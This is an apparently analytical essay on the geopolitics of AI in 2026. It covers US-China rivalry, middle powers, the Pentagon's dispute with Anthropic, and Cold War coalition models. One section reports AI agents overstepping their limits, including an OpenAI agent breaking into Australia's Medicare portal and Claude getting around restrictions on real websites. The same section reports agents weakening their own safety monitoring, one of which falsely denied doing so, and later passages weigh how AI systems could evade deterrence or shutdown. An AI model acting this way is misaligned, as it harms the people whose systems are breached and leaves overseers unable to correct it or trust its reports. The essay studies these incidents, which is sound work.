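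China has started to build barriers of its own. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, that it would ban or restrict from export. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet, and that licensing for open-source exports would be simpler.

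Under the draft, countries that want good AI without building it can still download Chinese models, which is the easiest way to get it. But the draft also shows that Beijing could cut off this access later. A government would keep any model it had already downloaded, but at the present pace of progress that model would be well behind newer ones within a year.

### The case for more AI powers

Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, argues that the AI race could become multipolar, with more countries able to compete. Her paper for Chatham House, a British research institute, identifies four trends:

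- Governments are spending heavily on defence, and on AI that has both military and civilian uses, which may help smaller countries build up their industries.
- AI companies are working more closely with their own governments and armed forces, which makes foreign customers distrust them.
- Many governments want "sovereign AI" so that they depend less on foreign suppliers.
- Investors worry that AI companies are overvalued. If the market fell, money might move from expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones.

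Bego separates the race to build the best model from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. Smaller countries are much better placed in the last two. Her first trend has a Cold War precedent, since military contracts helped create Silicon Valley.

Investment is still very unequal. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion from venture capitalists in the first ten months of 2025, while the big American cloud companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure that year. Bego's paper also covers only the near term and leaves out AGI. It makes a good case that more countries will have AI industries worth competing with, but it is much less certain that Washington or Beijing would have to change its plans because of them.

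A few countries already pass that test without frontier AI of their own. Taiwan makes the chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and South Korea makes much of the memory. If any of these countries stopped these exports, both AI powers would have to change course.

### What middle powers can do

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is much more pessimistic about countries below the top two. It assumes that no international agreement stops dangerous AI development and that AI takes over most AI research. Under those assumptions, whoever has the best AI improves it fastest, so the leader's advantage "can only grow". The race ends with one superpower dominating the world, a trailing superpower attacking before it is too late, or people losing control of the AI.

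Middle powers have three main options in this scenario, all of them poor:

1. Suppliers such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold what AI projects need. This would cause delay, but the superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within "a handful of years".
2. Countries with large enough nuclear arsenals could threaten to use them if a superpower went too far. They would struggle to define the red line, and their only threat would be a catastrophic war, so a superpower might not believe them.
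3. A country could ally itself with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

An ally that relies on a patron to win the AI race does well only if the patron wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects the ally's independence. If the patron had an even chance of winning and an 80 percent chance of meeting each later condition, the ally would do well about 26 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.8³). These odds are invented, but even fairly favourable odds at each stage can leave the ally with a poor chance overall.

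Allies have some bargaining power before the race is over. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for American AI and large investments in data centres. The Emirates used its money and energy to get good terms, and Chatham House considers it a valued partner. Its position would weaken if the United States no longer needed that money or energy.

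Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers build factories, robots, batteries and chips rather than try to build frontier AI, since a country with very good AI would still want those goods. It also suggests that they keep any nuclear second-strike capability they have, and use their influence early to ensure that a superintelligence would refuse to crush them. The advice on industry seems sound whether or not superintelligence arrives. The advice on superintelligence requires a superpower to build its most important technology partly to other countries' specifications, and to let them check that it has.

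### Two powers, or only one

Segal describes AI as "currently bipolar" and thinks middle powers would never catch up if AI systems began improving themselves rapidly. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* goes further, since its logic implies that the second power would eventually lose its place too. The concentration of chips supports Segal's view. No other country has close to as much computing power as the United States or China, and the cost of entry is rising.

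The evidence for a single winner is weaker. Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of American ones since 2023, even though China has far fewer chips. If one country were already pulling ahead, the gap should be widening. On cyber tasks, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were closer to the frontier in July 2026 than through most of 2025, and that the gap has broadly held since. But AI has not yet taken over AI research, and the paper predicts that the leader will pull away once it does. If progress sped up, the same gap in months would also mean a larger gap in ability.

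A country that loses the AI race could still count as a power. Russia has very little AI computing power, but its nuclear arsenal means neither Washington nor Beijing can ignore it. If Fearon is right that a lead in AI will not overcome a secure nuclear force, China would also remain a power even if its AI companies fell years behind. The world of late 2026 therefore has two AI powers but at least three states whose choices the others must take into account.

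Europe is the most likely new power. Its countries have French and British nuclear weapons, ASML's chipmaking machines, open-weight models from the French company Mistral and a large market. But no single government controls all of these, and other powers find it hard to plan around a group of countries that cannot quickly decide whose side to take. If a crisis or an American withdrawal from Europe pushed these countries to act together, Europe could become a power much faster than China did after 1955, because it already has most of what it would need.

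## Companies, armed groups and AI systems as actors

The American, Soviet and Chinese governments could bargain with one another because each owned its nuclear weapons, decided when to use them and would suffer if it chose badly. Private companies own most of the best AI systems, anyone can download good ones, and in 2026 some AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. Threats and promises that worked between governments may not work on these companies, users and AI agents.

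### Four conditions for deterring an actor

A threat can deter an actor only if four things are true:

1. Others can find it.
2. It has something to lose that others can reach.
3. It understands the threat, including what it must not do.
4. It controls its own conduct, so that a decision to hold back has an effect.

An actor that meets all four conditions may still decide that the gain is worth the punishment. Cold War strategists spent little time on most of these conditions, because a government plainly has cities to lose, reads diplomatic notes and commands its armed forces.

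| Actor | Can others find it? | What can it lose? | Does it understand threats? | Does it control its conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War government | Yes | Its cities and its hold on power | Usually | Mostly |
| AI company | Yes | Contracts, chips, legal permission to operate | Yes | Its decisions, but not everything its models do |
| Armed group | Often only after an attack | Sometimes very little | Usually | Depends on its discipline |
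| AI system acting without authority | Perhaps, but not every copy | Unclear | It can read one, but may not act on it | Unclear |

### Companies and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An AI company is easy to find and threaten, but it is less clear that a government controls the AI the company builds for it. Boeing made the Minuteman missile but had no say in its targets once the Air Force had it in a silo. In 2026 the American military fell out with one of its AI suppliers over the supplier's say in how its AI was used.

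The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history of the US government's dealings with Anthropic. American intelligence and defence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

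On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree to lift its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without them. The label would have marked Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act would have meant treating it as essential. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

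Anthropic met all four conditions. It knew exactly what the government wanted and what would happen if it refused, and it had a lot to lose. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company told a court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic still refused, so a government can't assume that a company will give way just because the threat is clear and the potential losses are large.

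Two courts then disagreed about whether the punishment was legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude inside military systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

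A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That case concerned a different law, which lets agencies exclude technology that could threaten national security. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had recently argued about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

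Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

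Part of the government's case would apply to any supplier, because changing supplier will not help if the problem is that the technology is unpredictable. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The dispute suggests that the American government had good control over the copies of Claude it was running but much less over how Anthropic designed them. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce its usage policy by technical means. But Anthropic decided how to train Claude and whether to supply the next version. A missile maker has less leverage than Anthropic because missiles go out of date much more slowly than AI models.

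The appeals ruling confirms that the government may exclude a company, but that doesn't mean it can command one. The Pentagon seems to have known that excluding Anthropic had drawbacks, since it wanted the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring contractors from using it. As late as August, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on the company's new Mythos model.

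The Pentagon can do without any one supplier while several companies have models of similar quality. If one company got far ahead, the government would have to accept its terms or try to force it to change them. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests the government might try to force the company, though the courts could stop it. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back.

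This also affects what Washington can promise a rival. When it agreed to freeze its missile launchers in 1972, Soviet negotiators did not need to worry about whether Boeing would comply. An agreement to limit frontier AI would bind companies that own the chips and the models and can challenge the government in court. Chinese companies are closer to their government, which may make it easier for Beijing to enforce a limit but would also make it harder for an outsider to check whether Beijing had enforced it.

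### Armed groups and mass-casualty weapons

James Fearon argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the biggest security danger from advanced AI is probably not one great power getting ahead of another. He is more worried about individuals and small groups getting weapons that only states could make before. His argument has four steps:

1. Even a large lead in AI is unlikely to let one country conquer another that has secure nuclear forces.
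2. Governments have reasons not to use biological and chemical weapons. Their enemies could reply in kind, treaties forbid such weapons, and a disease might spread to their own people.
3. These reasons matter much less to a terrorist group or a lone attacker.
4. If AI let anyone make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

The last step depends more on how many people can make such a weapon than on anyone becoming more violent. Suppose each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to make one in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year is then about 0.1 percent if 1,000 people have the ability, 63 percent if a million do, and over 99.9 percent if ten million do. Even if threats of punishment deterred nine out of ten would-be attackers in the last case, the chance of an attempt would still be 63 percent.

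Armed groups can also be hard to find and may have little to lose. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect, a scientist at an army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Governments sometimes threaten whoever shelters a group instead, as the United States did with the Taliban after the attacks of September 2001. The threat of retaliation had not prevented those attacks, and threatening a host government cannot stop a person with a laptop if that government does not know he is there.

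The evidence since 2025 supports Fearon most clearly on cyberattacks. The open-weight model that built cheap attacks on Firefox did work that once would have needed a skilled team. AI also does well on difficult biology questions. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), expert virologists correctly answered 22 percent of difficult laboratory questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 model answered 44 percent.

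Making a weapon takes practical skill as well as knowledge. Researchers at Active Site, a non-profit group, ran a randomised trial in mid-2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those used in work with viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 percent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models in that trial are now badly out of date, so the result is fairly weak evidence of what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

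Fearon himself notes that making a chemical or biological agent in quantity and delivering it are separate problems, and that a group doing this work is easier to detect. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. Its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s apparently hurt nobody, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than it might have. Fearon singles out agents that spread by themselves because they would remove much of the delivery problem. He cites a 2025 review that found experts divided on whether anyone could use AI to design an effective pandemic pathogen.

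His ranking of the dangers is plausible but uncertain. An attack by a small group seems more likely than an AI-assisted war between nuclear powers, but it would usually kill far fewer people, except if it used a successful pandemic weapon. The ranking also depends on his argument that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI. If he is wrong, a great-power lead becomes much more dangerous.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

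AI systems themselves began to cause trouble across borders in 2026. The best documented case is the breach of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending as part of the company's internal work. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into the country's Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access.

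| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address the Medicare agency keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
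| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials find out | 92 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay, but Australian officials added nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company took "way too long" to tell his government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained directly to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Albanese could not punish the agent, but he could identify its owner and put pressure on the company.

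The same delay would be much more dangerous after a breach of a Chinese military network, because Beijing might discover the breach on its own and spend nearly three months wondering what Washington intended. The incident channel between the two governments would not help, because Washington can't report what an American company hasn't told it.

By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). A few days later the company described two in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

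Anthropic had similar problems. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had got around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

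These incidents show that AI agents can act in ways nobody intended on computers in other countries, and that their owners may not notice for weeks. But they are not evidence that any AI system has become an independent power with its own aims. The Medicare agent was trying to finish a job people had given it. Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic has disclosed suggests that their agents built up resources, worked together over a long period or survived an attempt to switch them off. The two monitoring cases are the most troubling, because an agent that weakens its own supervision is harder to correct, whatever its reason.

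The companies disclosed only what they had found and chosen to report. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If one run in a hundred million went wrong like this, two billion runs would produce about twenty incidents. As companies run more agents, their failure rates will have to fall just to keep the number of incidents steady.

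### Could an AI system become an actor in its own right?

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list "the emergence of artificial entities with their own agency" among five hard security problems that artificial general intelligence could bring. The others are sudden "wonder weapons", a shift in the balance of power, non-experts building weapons of mass destruction, and general instability. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sets aside the possibility that AI will take control of military forces on a large scale and start wars by itself, which he considers unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term.

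The two positions are compatible, because Mitre and Predd name a problem that could arise, while Mueller judges how likely one extreme form of it is in the next few years. An AI system could do great harm without commanding an army, for instance by damaging a power grid in a way that a government mistook for an enemy attack. Mueller wrote in 2025 that he did not expect artificial general intelligence before the 2030s. Several forecasters have since moved their predicted dates earlier, and if they are right, governments have less time to avoid the outcome he had in mind. Fearon, who goes through the same list of five problems, says he has no considered view on this one.

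It's not clear what a threat would mean to an AI system. Threatening to delete a system makes sense only if it has aims beyond its current task and will change its behaviour to protect them. An agent that exists only for an afternoon's research has nothing to lose after that. Its developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but this changes the agent's tendencies and does not deter it as a threat deters a government.

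In the simplest model, a future AI system with lasting aims compares its chance of achieving them if it obeys with its chance if it disobeys, and picks the better one. If obeying gives it no chance, it will disobey whenever disobeying offers any, so even a 99 percent chance of being caught and shut down would not deter it. If its overseers offered it a 10 percent chance in return for obeying, a threat that cut its chance from disobeying to 5 percent would deter it. Threats therefore work best alongside an offer, which was also true of Cold War diplomacy.

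Neither side could easily trust such a deal. A company that can retrain or delete a system may do so after getting what it wants, and no court would make it keep its word. A system that is becoming more capable cannot guarantee that it will keep the bargain once it no longer has to. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, with an AI system in place of the rising state. The agent's false denial to OpenAI suggests that the overseers would also have trouble checking what the system had done.

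Copying makes AI systems even harder to deter. Threatening to delete one copy of a model may not change its behavior if others keep running, and investigators may not find them all. For the systems of 2026, governments have much more to gain from pressuring the people who run them than from trying to deter the systems themselves.

### Cold War governments did not control everything either

A sceptic could reply that the three Cold War governments were never the single, disciplined actors that theories of deterrence describe. The Soviet officers who shot down the U-2 over Cuba acted on their own, and by some accounts Lin Biao ordered China's alert of October 1969 before Mao had agreed to it. In January 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. Allies could also add to the danger, as Fidel Castro did during the Cuban missile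 crisis when he urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded the island.

The nuclear peace survived faulty equipment, reckless allies and commanders who acted alone, which is a good objection to any account in which deterrence needs perfect control. Mueller also argues that the historical evidence against accidental wars is strong, because a leader still has to decide to fight. If he's right, an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network will not start a war unless a government chooses to respond with force.

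Cold War governments could usually regain control quickly. Moscow rebuked the officers who shot down a U-2 during the Cuban missile crisis, and they obeyed its orders afterwards. A few months earlier, in June 1962, Kennedy had ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe so that neither a rogue officer nor an ally could use one without permission. Governments could do this because they owned the weapons and employed the people guarding them.

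That solution fits AI only in part. A government can order its own military to restrict its AI agents, but it has to persuade or compel a company, which may go to court. It has no authority over an armed group abroad that has downloaded a model. There is also far more to watch. The superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads between them, while one company reviewed billions of agent runs. The most important factor in the Cold War seems to have been that governments found out about their own mistakes soon enough to explain or correct them. The Medicare breach suggests that AI companies and governments are not yet good at this.

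### Whether a common danger could bring rivals together

AI systems out of human control and terrorists with AI-designed weapons would threaten both the United States and China. Fearon notes that the United States and the Soviet Union came to see a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and he thinks today's AI powers might do the same for AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons. Mazarr also suggests that Washington and Beijing coordinate against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

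Cold War arms treaties had a mixed record. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 brought the superpowers together, but China condemned it and did not join until 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 dealt with a danger that every country shared, but it had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Fearon warns that biotechnology is still very hard to monitor, because the same research can produce medicines or weapons and countries don't want to give up the medicines.

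A shared danger may not change behaviour if each country can gain by being careless. For example, two countries might each consider taking a shortcut in AI safety. A country that took it would gain 3 at the other's expense, but would also raise the chance of a disaster in which each would lose 100.

- If the shortcut raises the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, a country that takes it gains 3 and expects to lose 1. Both therefore take it. Their advantages cancel out, and each ends up 2 worse off than if neither had.
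- If it raises the chance by 5 points, a country that takes it gains 3 and expects to lose 5. Neither wants the shortcut, even without an agreement.

Governments' beliefs about the danger could therefore matter more than whether they share that danger. In this example, a government will take the shortcut unless it thinks doing so adds more than 3 percentage points of risk.

Statements from late 2026 suggest that both governments are at least taking the danger more seriously. In November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The article warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that runaway progress could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such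 an authoritative Chinese outlet.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement on military decisions.

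Bessent's version appears close to one of the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop in February. The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier setting the limit, so it might accept the same rule from a president. But neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance, and neither has made any concessions so far.

Washington and Beijing will probably agree more easily on armed groups than on AI systems. Neither gains much from terrorists having better weapons, although either might be tempted to protect a useful proxy. Slowing AI development to keep it under control would require both to give up something they want. They would give up very little by requiring companies to report a runaway agent to their own government within days, and that government could then warn the other before it drew its own conclusions.

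## Balancing one rival against another

People remember the Cold War triangle mainly for two lessons. One is that a power gains by keeping better relations with each of its rivals than they have with each other, as the United States did in the early 1970s. The other is that two weaker powers can join forces to check the strongest. A government that feared a rival's lead in AI might try either strategy, but both take time and need partners with something to offer.

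### Which two powers join forces

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow tried to predict which two of three rivals would form a coalition, using only their relative strength. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, lists his assumptions:

1. A stronger member can control a weaker one and will try to.
2. Each member would rather control two others than one, and one rather than none.
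3. Strengths add up, so a coalition is as strong as its two members together.
4. If a strong member tries to force a weaker one into a bad bargain, it will provoke a coalition against itself.

Call the powers A, B and C, from strongest to weakest. Caplow's prediction depends on whether A is stronger than the other two combined.

| Strength of A, B and C | A compared with B and C together | Caplow's prediction |
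|---|---|---|
| 45, 30, 25 | Weaker | C joins either A or B |
| 50, 30, 20 | Equal | A joins either B or C |
| 60, 24, 16 | Stronger | No coalition |

In the top row, A and B both want C as a partner, because each would be the stronger member of a coalition with C. C would be the junior partner either way, and Caplow did not say which partner C would choose. The weakest power can therefore decide the outcome. Dittmer makes a similar point about China in his chapter of Clark's *The Changing Dynamics of the Relations* (2011).

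In the middle row, B and C can stop A from dominating them but cannot dominate A. Caplow thought one of them would do better to join A and help it dominate the other.

Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, reaches the opposite conclusion from almost the same numbers. He gives the three powers 9, 6 and 3 points, so A again equals the other two combined, and the stronger partner in a coalition takes two-thirds of the loser's points. If C helps A destroy B, A ends up with 13 points and C with 5. If C helps B destroy A, B ends up with 12 and C with 6. C should therefore join B, because it would be less outmatched afterward. Motin assumes that players want to survive next to their former partner, rather than to control another player as Caplow assumes.

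Motin tested his argument on three ancient systems of three great powers, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in China. The two weaker states usually opposed the strongest, though in the sixth-century Chinese case they never openly allied. Major wars still broke out about every 19 years, compared with every 35 years or more in systems with two great powers or more than three. R. Harrison Wagner had argued that three equal powers should be peaceful, because if one attacked another, the third would have to rescue the victim. Three cases from before gunpowder can't settle the question for nuclear states. Motin also leaves out the Cold War triangle, because China could not reliably retaliate.

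The Cold War triangle is also poor evidence that two weaker powers will check the strongest. In 1972 the United States, the strongest of the three, aligned with China, the weakest, against the Soviet Union. If strength is measured in warheads, Caplow would have predicted no coalition, since the United States had 69 percent of the three countries' total in 1970. Stephen Walt's theory, which Tancredi's *Estados Unidos, China e Rússia* applies to the case, fits better. Walt argued that states unite against whoever seems most threatening, and that distance and apparent intentions matter as well as strength. The Soviet Union had divisions on China's border, while the United States was across an ocean.

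### What the pivot gains and risks

Dittmer (2016), in *China, Southeast Asia, and the United States*, ranks the positions a state can occupy in a triangle.

| Position, from best to worst | Good relations | Bad relations |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot between two hostile rivals | 2 | 0 |
| One of three friends | 2 | 0 |
| One of two partners against an outsider | 1 | 1 |
| One of three enemies | 0 | 2 |
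| Outsider facing two partners | 0 | 2 |

A power's position in the strategic triangle depends partly on how the other two powers treat each other. The pivot has two friends, just as it would if all three powers were friendly, but those friends compete for its favour. The outsider has two enemies that cooperate, whereas if all three powers were hostile, its enemies would also be at odds with each other.

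According to Tancredi, each pattern calls for different tactics. Among three friends, each has to watch for the other two combining against it. An outsider should try to split the two partners, courting the weaker one if they are unequal. A pivot has to remain a more attractive partner to each rival than the rivals are to each other.

Henry Kissinger wanted the United States to have more options with Moscow and Beijing than they had with each other. This required each to be closer to Washington than to the other, but they did not have to be enemies. He preferred to side with the weaker of the two because it would feel more threatened and need more help. He also warned that rivals might retaliate if they thought the state balancing between them was manipulating them.

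The United States seemed to benefit quickly from its opening to China. Moscow invited Nixon to a summit within weeks of his July 1971 announcement that he would visit China, and the superpowers signed their missile agreements in Moscow in May 1972. But the opening was not the only cause of the agreements, since Washington and Moscow had announced a breakthrough in the talks in May 1971, before Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing.

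China gained too. According to an account cited in Dittmer's 1981 article, the Americans rebuffed Soviet hints about a strike on China and let Beijing know about both the hints and the refusal. The United States gave up very little, and China learned that Moscow would not have American support.

The US opening to China largely hurt America's allies. Washington had promised to coordinate its China policy with Japan but gave it no warning, and the National Security Archive counts the opening among the shocks that soured relations with Tokyo for years. Taiwan lost more, because the United States ended their defence treaty and withdrew its forces from the island to establish full relations with Beijing in 1979.

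The position did not last either. China had taken it over by 1983, and once the Soviet Union collapsed, Washington had much less strategic use for China. A state that becomes a pivot by accident may lose the position sooner. *Unintending Pivot*, a study of the United States between Beijing and Taipei, finds that such states are less committed to the role and tend to tilt to one side, which leaves two partners against an outsider. American policy tilted toward Taipei around presidential elections and back toward Beijing between elections.

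A pivot therefore needs two rivals that remain wary of each other, and it must be able to withhold something they both want. An AI power could withhold access to its chips or its best closed models, but it would get little leverage from a model that anyone can download.

### How much time a coalition needs

For two weaker powers to check a stronger one, several things have to happen, and each depends on different conditions:

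1. Both must see the same country as the main threat, so they need a fair idea of its strength and intentions.
2. They must reach an agreement before it outgrows them both, so the balance has to shift slowly.
3. They must be able to combine their strength, so what they have must add up.
4. Neither must desert, so each has to remain better off inside the coalition.

The second step took Washington and Beijing about three years, though both were interested early on. Nixon ordered a study of China policy on 5 February 1969, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Vol. XVII, China, 1969-1972*. That December, Pakistan's president passed on his country's impression that China would resume talks "without insisting on preconditions", according to a memorandum in the U.S. Department of State's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. Kissinger reached Beijing on 9 July 1971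 and Nixon followed in February 1972. The Soviet stockpile grew by roughly 40 percent in that time, but this did not change what either government could hope to gain from the other.

Suppose countries A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 units of strength, and B and C begin talks on an alliance against A. Together they match A. If A grows by half before they agree, and B and C do not grow, A has 75 of 125 units, or 60 percent of the total. If A doubles, it has 100 of 150, or 67 percent, and the new allies together are half as strong as A.

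How long they have depends on how much faster A grows than they do. The table uses the 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's AI computing power as A's growth rate.

| Annual growth of B and C | When A reaches 60 percent | A's share after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | After 4 months | 97% |
| 2.5-fold | After about 18 months | 70% |
| 3.3-fold, the same as A | Never | 50% |

In the bottom row, all three become about 36 times as strong in three years, yet B and C can still match A. Fast growth does not prevent balancing if everyone shares in it, as the leading countries largely have so far. The top row is closer to what people fear from AI that automates its own research, though the other two would probably get stronger in that case too.

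In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider a country that is permanently behind in AI and can either attack the leader's AI or wait. As in Powell's model of preventive war, attacking is more tempting if the leader's gains arrive abruptly rather than gradually. They also suggest that a country is less likely to attack if it thinks it has time to respond in some other way.

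The scenario has no third country, but a country that is behind in AI could respond by finding an ally. This would work best when AI improves gradually, which is also when that country has least to fear. After an abrupt breakthrough, it would need an ally much more but have far less time to find one. Existing allies could act quickly, but former enemies that needed three years to arrange a visit probably could not.

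### Sharing AI with an ally

Allies can share AI much faster than they can build a missile force. A government can copy a trained model to a partner in hours and keep the original. Chips are more like missiles, because a country that gives some to an ally has fewer for itself.

To see why this matters, suppose a country's strength is its supply of chips multiplied by the quality of its model. B has 15 units of chips and a model of quality 2, which gives it a strength of 30. C has 20 units of chips but a model of quality 1, so its strength is 20. B could help in three ways:

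- It could give C a copy of its model. C's strength would rise to 40 and the pair's to 70, well above A's 50.
- It could let C use the model on B's own chips. C would get better AI, but the pair's total would stay at 50, because B could no longer use those chips for itself.
- It could lend C 5 units of chips. The total would fall to 45, because those chips would now be running a worse model.

Giving C a copy adds by far the most strength, but B can't take it back. If C later joined A, the two would have a combined strength of 90 against B's 30. If B had given C only access, it could end the service and face a combined strength of 70 instead. A copy would also make C stronger than B, so B would no longer be the senior partner. Governments may therefore withhold the help that would most strengthen their alliance.

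The Soviet Union had a similar problem with China. It supplied equipment and training for the Chinese nuclear programme in the 1950s and withdrew its experts in 1960, but the Chinese kept what they had learned and tested a bomb four years later. When the United States lost its listening posts near the Caspian Sea in Iran's revolution, Deng Xiaoping suggested that it could monitor Soviet missile tests from China, according to a report that Dittmer cites. This help was easier to withdraw than nuclear training, because Beijing could have closed the monitoring stations at any time.

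Unlike bomb designs, a shared model soon goes out of date. A partner that left the alliance would keep the model but not get the next version. At the present pace of AI development, this gives the supplier some leverage over its ally after a few months, though not in the first crisis.

Access through a provider creates a different kind of dependence. Segal points out that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in disputes over taxes or regulation. An ally might lose its AI in a dispute with a company even while its alliance with that company's government remained strong. The ally could reduce this risk by keeping an open-weight model in reserve.

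Allies would also have trouble pooling their computing power. Two countries can easily divide up ordinary work, such as running many copies of a model, but training one very large model across their data centres is harder. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a country would need to redirect its computing power to a national purpose in an emergency. Two allies might have enough chips between them and still need months to agree on who could use them.

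AI could eventually make some allies less necessary. Pruet and colleagues compare this to Germany's invention of a way to make nitrogen compounds for explosives without imported saltpetre, which they say slowly unsettled alliances. Researchers are now using AI to look for alternatives to rare earths. If they succeed, countries that supply rare earths will have less to bargain with.

### Whether nuclear powers need allies

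The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1980s that secure nuclear forces make a country nearly impossible to conquer, and James Fearon has extended that argument to rivals with advanced AI. The argument also implies that such a country needs allies less, because it can deter an invasion without joining a coalition. That weakens the case for balancing, both during the Cold War and now.

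China's behaviour fits this fairly well. In 1969 it had few usable nuclear weapons and began looking for help. By 1982 foreign governments had taken its deterrent seriously for several years, and that year it announced an independent foreign policy and moved away from the United States. But it was also angry about American arms sales to Taiwan, and Moscow was making friendly gestures, so its deterrent may have had little to do with the change.

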